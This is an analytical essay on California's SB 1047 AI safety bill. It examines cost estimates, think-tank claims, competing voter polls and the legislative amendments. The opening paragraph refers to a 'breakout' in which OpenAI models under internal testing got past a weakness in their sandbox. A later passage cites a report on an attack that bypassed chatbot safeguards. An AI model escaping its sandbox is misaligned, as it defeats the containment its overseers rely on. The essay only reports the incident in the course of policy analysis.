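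It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the breakout. The bill required developers to assess a model for critical harm before release or commercial use, so that duty would not yet have covered models in internal testing. The duties that began before training would have applied if the models were above the bill's thresholds, as they probably were. OpenAI would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against misuse and the ability to shut the models down. But it already had its own safety rules, and Constantin reports that it is rewriting them because of the breakout. An annual outside audit might have found the weakness in the sandbox earlier, if the auditors had known to look for it.

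## Studies of what the bill would cost

Many opponents argued that SB 1047 would be expensive to comply with and would drive AI companies out of California. Trade associations, think tanks and legislative staff all commented on this in 2024, but apparently nobody estimated what a developer would have paid to comply or how many companies would have left. The closest thing to an economic study was a six-page slide deck by the consulting firm Encina Advisors. The California Chamber of Commerce used the slides in its campaign against the bill.

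### What Encina concluded

Three days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted, Encina Advisors published *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), in which it concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of the bill. In the next bullet point, the firm conceded that the loss was "difficult" to quantify, and its slides give no estimate or range for the share of companies or jobs that would leave. Encina reported no survey of companies and did not compare SB 1047 with any earlier law that had driven an industry out of a state.

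Encina argued that California leads the world in AI, that the industry is growing fast, and that the bill would drive companies away by making them unsure about their liability. It supported the first two points with figures from Forbes, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and others, but had only one slide on the bill. One of that slide's two sources was a Stanford report on an attack that got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and several other models. The report was relevant because a developer whose safeguards can always fail might hesitate to promise that no unreasonable risk remained.

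The other source was Midha's interview for Andreessen Horowitz. Encina repeated his questions about which costs counted toward the $100 million threshold, even though the legislature had settled the fine-tuning question more than seven weeks earlier.

Encina offered no evidence for the last step of its argument, that uncertainty would lead companies to leave California. In the detailed slides, it wrote that moving to another state "could be attractive" and that California "could lose out" on income tax, and only in the headline did it predict that companies "will" go.

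### What the figures measure

Encina counted 3,496 workplaces, 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages in 2023, and calculated that the workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These totals cover a single category in the government's classification of industries, research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology. According to Encina, the category includes OpenAI and Anthropic. It also includes many employers that had nothing to do with the bill, such as laboratories that work on crops, chemicals or electronics. It probably leaves out Google and Meta, two of the companies the bill was most likely to cover, because their main businesses are search and social media.

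The tax figure works out to about $16,700 a worker, which is what a single person earning the sector's average wage of $215,968 would pay. The state would have lost roughly $19 million a year if 1 percent of the jobs had left California, and about $186 million if 10 percent had left. The loss is easy to calculate for any assumed share of jobs, but the share itself needed research.

Some of the other figures are also doubtful:

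- Encina wrote that California's revenue from capital gains taxes had risen from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase". The increase is about 132 percent, so the mistake weakened Encina's own case.
- It reported that Bay Area companies posted 59 percent of AI-related job advertisements in the United States, and two lines later that all of California had 15.31 percent. The figures come from different data companies, which probably counted different kinds of jobs, but Encina did not comment on the gap.
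- It wrote that the 32 California companies on a Forbes list of 50 promising AI companies had received 91.1 percent of all AI funding in the world. That is probably their share of the money raised by the 50 companies on the list.

Encina's own data supported a better argument that it did not make. Bay Area AI startups raised 52.6 percent of the world's AI startup funding in 2023 from 16.6 percent of the deals, or about $34 million a deal. The companies that raise the largest sums are the most likely to train a model costing over $100 million. So a bill that covered only a few companies could still have affected a large share of the investment, which is a reasonable answer to supporters who thought the economic risk was small because few developers were covered.

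CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* reported the findings to the Chamber's readers. It repeated the 32 percent mistake and chose the 59 percent figure over the 15 percent one. It left out Encina's admission that the loss was difficult to quantify, and presented the sector's totals as "a glimpse at the potential fallout" if the companies left. Readers could easily have concluded that the bill put 111,259 jobs at risk.

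The Office of the Governor (2024) wrote in the veto message that California was home to "32 of the world's 50 leading" AI companies, a figure that resembles Encina's count. The Forbes list covers only privately held companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta. The similarity is weak evidence that the study influenced Newsom, because he may have taken the number straight from Forbes, and he used it to describe the industry's size, not to suggest that companies would leave.

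### Who stood behind the study

The slides do not name a client. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a charity affiliated with the Chamber, posts them on its website and lists the study among its own reports. The file's title includes the words "Job Killers 2024", and "job killer" was the Chamber's name for the bills it most wanted to defeat. The foundation or the Chamber probably paid for the work, though neither seems to have said so. The Chamber's article on the study mentioned no connection.

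The study comes close to the disguised advocacy that Pielke objects to. It looks like the work of an honest broker, because the foundation promises "accurate, impartial and objective research" and Encina did not recommend how to vote. But Encina relied on one side's reading of the bill and did not consider any benefits, and an organization leading the opposition used the result.

In May 2025, Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* estimated the cost of SB 7, a bill on employers' use of automated decision systems. It estimated how many Californians faced decisions about promotions (3.4 million), could earn bonuses (2.4 million) or could ask for their data (10.7 million). It then assumed that a small share would appeal or make a request, and arrived at a cost to businesses of at least $523.7 million a year. Readers can dispute the assumed rates because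 the study states them. For SB 1047, Encina could have listed the likely developers and estimated the cost of the audits, tests and legal work in the same way.

### Think tanks and trade groups

Dean Ball published his first critique the week Wiener introduced the bill. He was then at the Hoover Institution and wrote on his own behalf. He later became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Lawfare identified him by that post after the veto. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional, he predicted that the fees for the proposed Frontier Model Division might be "quite high, perhaps even a kind of implicit tax". He gave no figure, and he does not appear to have published one at Mercatus either. He disclosed more about his reasoning than most participants did, telling readers that he was not a lawyer and that his argument assumed open-source AI does more good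 than harm.

Ball also tried to show how hard the required safety assessment would be. He asked GPT-4, in broken English, for an email telling the staff of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords, and it wrote a polished one that a hacker could have used. He concluded that a developer could never rule out this kind of help. However, the definition he quoted counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Ball thought GPT-4 might fall below the bill's threshold. If so, a hacker could get the same email without a covered model, and the example would not meet that definition.

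His best question was whether the bill applied only to companies in California or to any model distributed there. If it applied to any model distributed there, a company that moved to Austin would keep all its duties unless it also stopped serving Californians. None of the groups that predicted an exodus seems to have addressed this question, although their prediction depended on the answer.

In June, staff of two think tanks, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and the R Street Institute, signed a letter with eight others, mostly from think tanks and advocacy groups, asking legislators to substantially change or withdraw the bill. They wrote that compliance would be "expensive and time-consuming" and that, because California relies on capital gains taxes, "even a marginal shift" of startups to other states could damage its finances. This claim was more careful than Encina's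 because it did not require a mass departure, but it still depended on startups moving in response to a bill that placed duties on very few of them.

The signatories also correctly pointed out an odd effect of the dollar threshold. Because computing gets cheaper, one company might spend just over $100 million on a model and take on all the bill's duties, while a competitor could train an equally capable one six months later for less and have none. The final bill still had this effect. But the first company would not have been "regulated in perpetuity", as the signatories claimed, since the duty to certify compliance lasted only while it used the model or offered it to others.

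R Street also signed the August veto letter, in which eight groups called the harms the bill targeted theoretical, and published it as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The groups warned of "burdensome compliance costs" but gave no amount. Their most specific complaint was that nobody could determine the "average market price" used in the bill's threshold, because large customers negotiate discounts on cloud computing. That could have caused a dispute over a model that cost close to $100 million, but the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate of the cost.

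The Context Fund's "Impacts Analysis", which the letter cited, proposes criteria for judging AI oversight systems, including whether they are cheap, and then collects statements by opponents of the bill. It does not estimate costs.

The Chamber of Progress, which also signed the letter, calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition" in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*. On its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, it wrote that companies would flee the state, "taking their tax revenue with them", but did not estimate how many. It also warned that California would have to pay to defend the law against a free-speech challenge, which was a fair point, since someone probably would have sued.

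### "Not onerous"

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the opposite view in June. Its staff called the duties "not onerous" because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power, the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and the shutdown duty applied only to models the developers controlled. The staff also wrote that the bill would not create "exorbitant costs" for startups training large models. They did not estimate any of the costs in dollars.

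The second reason was the strongest, because a law costs companies only what they would not have spent anyway. If the large developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, the additional cost was for audits, paperwork, lawyers and any delay. But a company can drop or shorten a voluntary test when it is in a hurry. The bill would have taken away that freedom, which would have been a burden on developers but also something supporters wanted.

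The same committee's amendments also made the bill more expensive by removing the "limited duty exemption", which let developers certify a model as harmless before training it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that still leaned in favor of the bill, said this change "probably makes compliance notably more expensive while not improving safety". It would have raised costs most for developers trailing the leading companies, since they could most easily have shown that their models added no new danger. The committee's staff called the bill's duties light without discussing this cost.

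A useful estimate would have started with a list of what developers would have to do. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, lists the requirements in the August text. Besides the safety plan, the tests and the yearly audit, a developer would have had to report each new release to the Attorney General within 30 days and protect the model from "advanced persistent threats", a term for skilled attackers such as foreign intelligence services. That security could have cost far more than the paperwork, though a company with a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars has its own reasons to buy it.

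The duty to take reasonable care had no fixed price. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, discussed this in a mainly legal critique. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, quoted a commenter on Astral Codex Ten who had applied a well-known formula from negligence law. Under it, a company must take a precaution if

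B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. The commenter set the loss at $100 trillion, about the value of the world economy, and the probability at 10 percent. Any precaution costing up to $10 trillion would then be compulsory. Rinehart agreed that this was absurd but thought it followed from putting such ideas into law.

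Courts ask how much a particular precaution would have reduced the risk, which is less than the whole risk unless that precaution would have removed the danger entirely. For the smallest financial loss the bill counted as critical harm, $500 million, a test that lowered the probability by one percentage point would be worth up to $5 million. If the risk were as remote as opponents believed, the law would have required very little additional care. Developers would still have had to pay for audits and lawyers, however, and after a disaster a jury might well have overestimated how likely it had been.

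The table orders the main analyses roughly from open advocacy to something nearer an honest broker.

| Analysis | Author and backing | Method | Main claim about cost | Vote sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Technology industry coalition | Argument and quotations | Companies will flee with their tax revenue | Veto |
| R Street Institute, joint letter | Eight groups; no funder named | Argument | "Burdensome compliance costs" | Veto |
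| International Center for Law & Economics, joint letter | Ten signatories; no funder named | Argument | Even a small shift of startups would hurt the budget | Major changes or withdrawal |
| Hyperdimensional | Dean Ball, in his own newsletter | Reading of the first draft | Fees could amount to a tax | Opposed; no specific request |
| Encina Advisors | Consultants; published by the Chamber's foundation, payer unnamed | Statistics on the sector | "Substantial portions" of the industry will close or leave | None |
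| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Legislative staff, paid by the state | Reading of the bill | "Not onerous" | Support implied |
| Brookings | Two of its staff; "a diverse array of funders" | Comparison of claims with the text | Little burden beyond existing law | None |

The Carnegie Endowment came closer to Pielke's description than any of these. Its commentary set out both Wiener's case and his critics' and warned that the debate over open models was not "simple or binary", but it did not estimate the bill's cost either.

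### The Brookings commentary

Brookings published its commentary after the legislature had finished, so Newsom was the only official it could still influence. According to the byline in Longterm Wiki's *Brookings*, it was written by Joshua Turner, a project assistant who has since left, and Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the institution's Center for Technology Innovation. They compared the bill's text with four claims by opponents, about the degree of certainty required of developers, perjury, the kill switch and which developers the bill covered.

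An advantage of the method is that anyone can repeat it. Turner and Turner Lee also distinguished between versions of the bill, which many participants did not do, and called the kill-switch claim "more ambiguous" than the others because the June wording was unclear. They acknowledged a defect in the May version, under which another company could have kept altering a model indefinitely while the original developer remained liable. They told Newsom to base his decision on the bill's actual text and likely consequences, but did not say whether he should sign it.

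The Brookings analysis, however, checked no claims by the bill's supporters. At least two in Wiener's July letter, on the $100 million threshold and on when the Attorney General could sue, would have failed the same test. A governor who relied on Brookings might therefore have assumed that only opponents had misread the bill.

They made their own mistake on the second point, writing that after the August amendments the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. That limit applied to fines but not to injunctions.

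They argued that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law, so the bill "largely clarifies" that duty and adds little burden. This is partly convincing for the safety testing. The argument does not apply to the yearly audit, the published safety plan or the shutdown capability, which they listed in the next sentence, and they had no figures to show that these were cheap.

Longterm Wiki, an online catalog of writing on AI risk, gives the commentary a credibility rating of four out of five, "inherited from publication venue". The rating is therefore for Brookings as a publisher and would have been the same if all four checks had been wrong. Most of them were right, but a reader has to compare them with the bill to find that out.

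### Later attempts to estimate costs

Six months after the veto, Rinehart (2025) returned to the subject with cost figures, though for different rules. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* began with official estimates for new California privacy regulations. Economists working for the state had assumed that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. The total came to between $89 million and $354 million, depending on how many of 52,326 businesses had to do one.

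Rinehart suspected that such figures were too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the risk assessment, Claude's and Grok's estimates were 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's were 90 to 250. He concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources.

The most relevant test was a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of very advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in all, or 333 hours each. For the first year, Claude estimated 1,140 hours per company, more than three times the department's figure, while Grok estimated 380 and ChatGPT 280.

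The language models' estimates differed by a factor of four, and nobody had compared them with any company's records, so they are weak evidence that the government's number was wrong. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and the models' figures a "gut check". His better evidence was a federal audit office's review of 200 official paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

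His figures give a rough idea of what reporting alone might have cost under SB 1047. Even Claude's 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000 at the $100.61 an hour that the state's economists assumed for lawyers. The chief executive of a payments company thought the federal rule could cost a business up to $815,500 a year, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered. These are minimum figures, because SB 1047 required much more than reports. But they suggest that paperwork would not have driven a large developer away, and that the serious economic objections were about liability, delay and the risk that the state would block a release.

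The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which gives California's legislature nonpartisan fiscal advice, reviewed a much stricter proposal in January 2026, because state law requires a fiscal review of proposed ballot measures. The measure would have created a commission to oversee frontier AI companies, with the power to revoke a company's safety certificate, delay its plans to build more capable systems and fine it up to 20 percent of its California revenue. The analysts expected the state to spend tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would generally cover through fees, assessments and penalties. The annual assessment could reach 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue.

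On departures, the analysts wrote that companies could respond by changing their research or investment plans, which would affect tax revenue, and that "whether this would occur is uncertain". Encina had described the same mechanism and confidently predicted its effect under a milder law. The analysts, who had no client with a position on the measure, declined to make that prediction for a harsh one. Their answer is less useful to a campaign, but it was right given the evidence available in either year.

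### Whether companies left

SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, took effect in January 2026 and is a partial test of the predictions. No large AI developer seems to have announced that it was leaving California because of the law. OpenAI asked in August 2026 for the law to be extended, which suggests that the company did not find it ruinous.

Announcements are weak evidence, though. A company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and hire in Texas, and founders who start elsewhere don't have to announce it. Repeating Encina's own measures for 2025 and 2026 would be a better test: California's 32 places on the Forbes list, the Bay Area's 52.6 percent of startup funding and the state's 15.31 percent of AI job postings. The foundation's list of reports still includes the 2024 study but no follow-up.

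Even a clear result would be better evidence about SB 53 than about SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the later law left out safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the shutdown capability, and penalties based on the cost of computing. Those were some of the most demanding parts of the vetoed bill. According to a California legislative committee analysis, SB 53 would cost the Department of Justice only low millions of dollars a year.

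Companies apparently stayed under SB 53, but that shows little about how they would have reacted to SB 1047's audits and large penalties. Encina expected uncertainty about liability to drive companies out, and SB 53 hardly tests that because it mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. If companies had left over a law this mild, the predictions about SB 1047 would look much better.

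AI investment has grown so quickly that California could lose some companies to other states and still have more of them every year. Comparing the state's totals before and after 2026 would hide such a loss. A fair test would have to look at California's share of the national industry, and at whether that share changed most among the few developers the law covers.

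## Competing opinion polls

In August 2024, pollsters for the California Chamber of Commerce told about a thousand likely voters that SB 1047 threatened small startups and would lead AI companies to leave California. Of those voters, 46 percent opposed the bill and 28 percent supported it. In polls from the bill's supporters, between 59 and 78 percent backed it. Most of those polls came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to campaign for government oversight of AI.

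| Commissioned by | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 38% |
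| AIPI | August, in the news by August 28 | Californians | 70% | – | – |
| Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered US voters | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| AIPI, with the bill's critic Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | 71% |

A dash means that the pollster's summary or the news coverage gave only the support figure. The margins of error ranged from 3 to just over 5 points, so chance cannot explain the 49-point gap between the Action Fund's result and the Chamber's. Most of the gap came from what respondents read before they answered.

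### How wording moved the answers

The Action Fund's pollster described a proposal that would make companies developing AI systems "test for safety risks before releasing them". If the tests showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as "creating biological weapons", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The full description, printed in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), includes no argument against the bill and omits what opponents disliked most at the time, including the new state office and the perjury clause. Few people would object to safety tests described this way. When respondents learned more about the bill's main provisions, support rose from 77 to 82 percent.

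In September, the polling company YouGov surveyed voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action, whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill. The survey used almost the same description of the bill as the earlier poll, and 78 percent of voters supported it. Between the two polls, legislators had removed the state office and the perjury clause and softened the legal standard. These changes are unlikely to have affected the answers, because neither description mentioned those provisions and both polls measured support for the idea of safety testing.

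AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) gave respondents arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents warned of red tape, companies moving away, and harm to small and open-source developers. This was much better practice, but AIPI wrote the opponents' case itself. It included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which criticizes people and gives voters no reason to dislike the bill itself.

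AIPI's polls do not show the public becoming more favorable to the bill over the summer. Support seemed to grow from 59 percent in July to 65 percent in early August, but opposition grew too because fewer people were undecided. Among those who took a side, the share supporting the bill slipped from 75 to 72 percent.

The option of answering "not sure" affected the results almost as much as the arguments did. In the first question of AIPI's July survey, 59 percent of respondents supported SB 1047. When a later question asked whether state representatives should vote for the bill, 47 percent of the same respondents said yes and 38 percent were unsure. AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and reported no "not sure" answers. Sixty percent chose "just right", presumably including many people who had just said they didn't know how their representatives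 should vote.

The September national poll, reported in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), shows the same effect. On the first question, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. The second offered only two answers, that Newsom should "sign it" or "reject it", and respondents split 80 to 20. Support rose by two points and opposition by eight, so most of the undecided seem to have leaned against the bill. The group nevertheless put the larger support figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The campaign page *Help spread the word!*, which recruited influencers to make videos for the bill, turned it into "80% of Americans support this common-sense regulation".

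AIPI made clear errors in reporting its July results. In *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, it reported that 73 percent of voters and 70 percent of tech workers wanted companies to test large models for catastrophic harm. AIPI's detailed tables give 67 and 60 percent, and the higher figures belong to the question about emergency shutdown. The release also gave tech workers' support for holding developers liable as 60 percent, when it was 73. Because that error understated support, the mistakes look like carelessness rather than spin. Overall, 64 percent of tech workers supported the bill, against 58 percent of everyone else. That gap is too small to mean much, since the margin of error was 5.2 points for the whole sample and must have been larger for tech workers alone.

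### The Chamber's question

Before mentioning the bill, the Chamber's polling firm, Bold Decision, had respondents read that experts thought AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The firm did not name the experts. Eleven million is about 100 times the number of jobs that Encina Advisors, in the study posted by the Chamber's foundation, counted in the sector that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. After reading the forecast, 80 percent of respondents said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead the AI industry.

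In the next question, respondents read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that "some say" such rules could drive investment and jobs out of the state.

The June text of the bill already capped penalties for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of training the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. The California Legislature kept both caps in the final text. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the caps were $10 million and $30 million.

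A first fine could have reached $20 million, the minimum for "tens of millions," only if the model had cost at least $200 million. A developer that broke the law twice could have owed tens of millions, but no small startup spends $100 million on computing power for one model.

The Chamber's best defense would have been the rule on fine-tuning. The July 3 version of the bill, which was current during the poll according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), set no minimum cost for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model. At the prices implied by the $100 million threshold, such a company would have spent about $30 million, so its fines would have been at most $3 million and then $9 million. They could have reached $13 million and $39 million if a court had also counted the cost of training the original model. But a company that can spend $30 million adapting one model is not small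 either, and cheaper computing would have reduced the fines along with the cost.

The rest of the sentence was also wrong. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, and the final text attached these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, not to disobeying officials. Fines for auditors and operators of computing clusters started at no more than $50,000 and were capped at $10 million in total for related violations. The bill did not cap damages, however, so the Chamber could have truthfully told voters that a developer might owe far more than $30 million after a disaster.

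The American Prospect reported that the Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full questions later that day. Chamber spokesperson Denise Davis told the magazine that the wording came directly from the bill. At least in the bill's final text, the findings mention startups as companies that should have access to computing power, not as targets for fines.

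Wiener called the Chamber's question a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly speaking, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, and it has to reach far more than a thousand people to be worthwhile. The Chamber ran a real survey that included a push question. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that, after such a question, it was surprising that "they only managed 46 percent opposition". That is a fair point, since more than half of the respondents were neutral or supported the bill even after reading that it would punish small companies and cost jobs.

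Rosenblatt's summary was more misleading than the result. He wrote that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five published questions asked whether such laws would do so. The concern about jobs that he attributed to voters was a danger his own firm had told them about.

One of the Chamber's findings is more credible. By 51 to 25 percent, voters thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level. A month later, in the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act. These results are compatible, since many people, including Yoshua Bengio, preferred a federal law but thought a state law was better than none.

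### The joint poll

After critics complained about its earlier polls, AIPI wrote the September one with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill. Ball had published critical analyses of SB 1047 for months before complaining in August, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, of "unelected bureaucrats" and "nebulous" guidelines. Researchers call a study that rivals design together an adversarial collaboration. The rivals agree on the method before they see the results, so the side that dislikes the results can't easily blame the method.

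The new description of the bill was more complete than the earlier ones, and AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* quotes it in full. Voters read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certification, create a state board, and let the Attorney General sue. Then they read that opponents feared "centralization of power within the AI industry" and harm to open-source AI, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

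AIPI and Ball then asked voters which side's arguments they agreed with more, and finally which side they agreed with after seeing who was on each.

| Question | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Democrats on supporters' side | Republicans on supporters' side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% |
| Whose arguments do you agree with more? | 54% | 28% | 61% | 46% |
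| The same choice, with names attached | 48% | 33% | 50% | 47% |

The named supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco Mayor London Breed, academic organizations, and many AI startups and investors. AIPI's summary of the opponents omits Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the poll question also omitted them, that probably helped the opponents, since 66 percent of voters in the Action Fund's poll did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety.

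The poll does not establish that the names caused the six-point drop in support for the bill, because AIPI and Ball changed more than the names. The final question also included new arguments about startups and California's lead in innovation, and the same people had already answered several questions about the bill. Democrats moved 11 points away from the bill when Pelosi and Breed appeared on the other side, while Republicans hardly moved, as one would expect if voters follow politicians they know. A controlled test would have split the sample at random and asked both halves the same question, including the names for only one half. Researchers who test whether advocacy damages trust in scientists use that kind of design. With about 500 people in each half, AIPI could have detected an effect of roughly six points.

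AIPI's announcement includes no statement from Ball, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the results. Agreeing that a question is fair does not commit anyone to the headline someone else puts on the answers. In its standard description of itself, included in the announcement, AIPI says it wants to "gauge and shape public opinion" and "pressure lawmakers to take action". That is unusually frank for an organization that runs polls, and it is a good reason to read the questions before the headlines.

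The joint poll largely supported AIPI's earlier work, finding 62 percent support where AIPI alone had found 59, 65 and 70. Although an opponent helped write the wording, supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. The poll did not support the Chamber's result, but the Chamber did not take part, and the objections Ball chose were about open-source AI and the concentration of power. A jointly written question about jobs and companies leaving might have produced a closer result, because voters probably care more about jobs than about who controls AI models. The poll also came more than two weeks after the Assembly had voted, too late to help any legislator.

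In their statement after the veto, the sponsors still claimed that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill, a figure from the May poll, though the later, fairer poll had found 62 percent.

### What a poll on an unfamiliar bill can measure

No published question covered whether respondents had already heard of SB 1047. In the Chamber's poll, 87 percent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that doesn't mean they knew about a state bill on training very large models. Most respondents were probably forming an opinion as they read. Their answers are decent evidence of how Californians felt about a short description of the bill, but they don't reliably show how people would have judged it after a real campaign.

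AIPI overstated its early August results. Its *Poll* reported that voters rejected changes proposed by Anthropic and that 56 percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division. Colson called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood. But in July a third of respondents had been unsure whether they wanted the division. Legislators removed it within two weeks of the August poll, and in September voters supported the amended bill almost as strongly as the old one, so they apparently had no firm view about the division.

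Opinions can also change quickly on subjects people understand much better. Wolffe's *Voter ID will be on the November ballot* reports a University of California, Berkeley, poll of 5,962 registered voters about a 2026 ballot measure on showing identification at the polls. Support fell from 56 percent when voters first read the proposal to 39 percent after they learned more about its sponsor and its opponents.

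A more expensive method is to teach people about a law before asking for their opinion. In a deliberative poll, participants study a subject and discuss it with each other and with experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 about Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. Deliberative polls show what informed voters might think, which legislators may find more useful than a first reaction. They don't predict how the public would vote, because most people will never spend that long on an AI bill.

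Majority support for a bill may not matter much to a politician, even when the poll is sound. In AIPI's July survey, 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported SB 1047, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. People tend to overstate how much a single issue affects their vote, so the true share for whom it would make no difference was probably higher.

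Advocates have kept commissioning polls of this kind. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, polled the districts of two members of Congress whose bill would block some state AI laws. It published the results as *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). The title describes the bill in its opponents' terms.

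## What legislators and the governor accepted

Legislators' choices about what to keep in SB 1047, and Newsom's decision on whether to sign it, are some evidence of whose arguments they believed. The evidence is imperfect because a legislator may accept a change to win a vote or save money without agreeing with the person who asked for it.

The table matches the main changes made in the Assembly with the argument behind each.

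| Change | Month in 2024 | Argument for it | Was the argument sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can no longer certify a model as harmless before training it | June | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet | Yes, though the Chamber of Commerce exaggerated the effect |
| New definitions of "developer" and "derivative" | June | Companies could escape the bill | Yes |
| Shutdown duty limited to models the developer controls | June and August | The duty would end open release | Partly, because the wording was unclear |
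| Perjury clause removed | August | Founders could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | No |
| "Reasonable assurance" becomes "reasonable care" | August | Developers would have to guarantee safety | Mostly no |
| $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | August | Cheaper computing could bring startups under the bill | Yes |
| Frontier Model Division removed | August | The state lacked the money and expertise to run it | Plausible |
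| Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | August | The state should punish harm and leave safety methods to developers | A choice of policy |

### The June amendments

Until June, the bill exempted developers from most of its duties if they certified before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this "a perpetual catch-22" because developers could not test a model without first training it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the objection at length, agreed that the rule was confusing, and removed the exemption.

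The Chamber had found a real defect but overstated it. It wrote that the rule "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether", but a developer that could not certify a model could still train it by accepting the bill's safeguards. The Chamber probably disliked the remedy, which made the bill stricter. The staff thought it made "little sense" to exempt some models from a bill that treated all models of that size as risky, so after June every developer of a covered model had to write a safety plan and assess the risks.

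The shutdown duty was also badly written. The text before the committee covered copies of a model held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception that depended on how the copy had come to be licensed. The Chamber called the exceptions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", which was fair. The staff wrote a shorter definition and explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware running a model instead of into the model itself. But the staff's wording created the ambiguity behind Li's "kill switch" argument, and legislators had to fix it in August. The Chamber had also asked legislators to place liability on the user who intended harm, but they never agreed.

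The committee found other defects without help from opponents, and most of them had made the bill too weak:

- The definition of "developer" excluded computing clusters. The staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there.
- A company could have copied a finished model onto other machines and claimed that the copy was an exempt "derivative".
- The bill told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The staff consulted a dictionary and worried that this required only an effort at self-restraint.

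To show that an exemption was too broad, they gave the example of a robot going on a stabbing spree that its maker could just as easily have carried out with a knife. The example was poor because the clause on autonomous crimes then applied only to damage of at least $500 million, which a stabbing spree would almost never cause. The same amendments added mass casualties to that clause.

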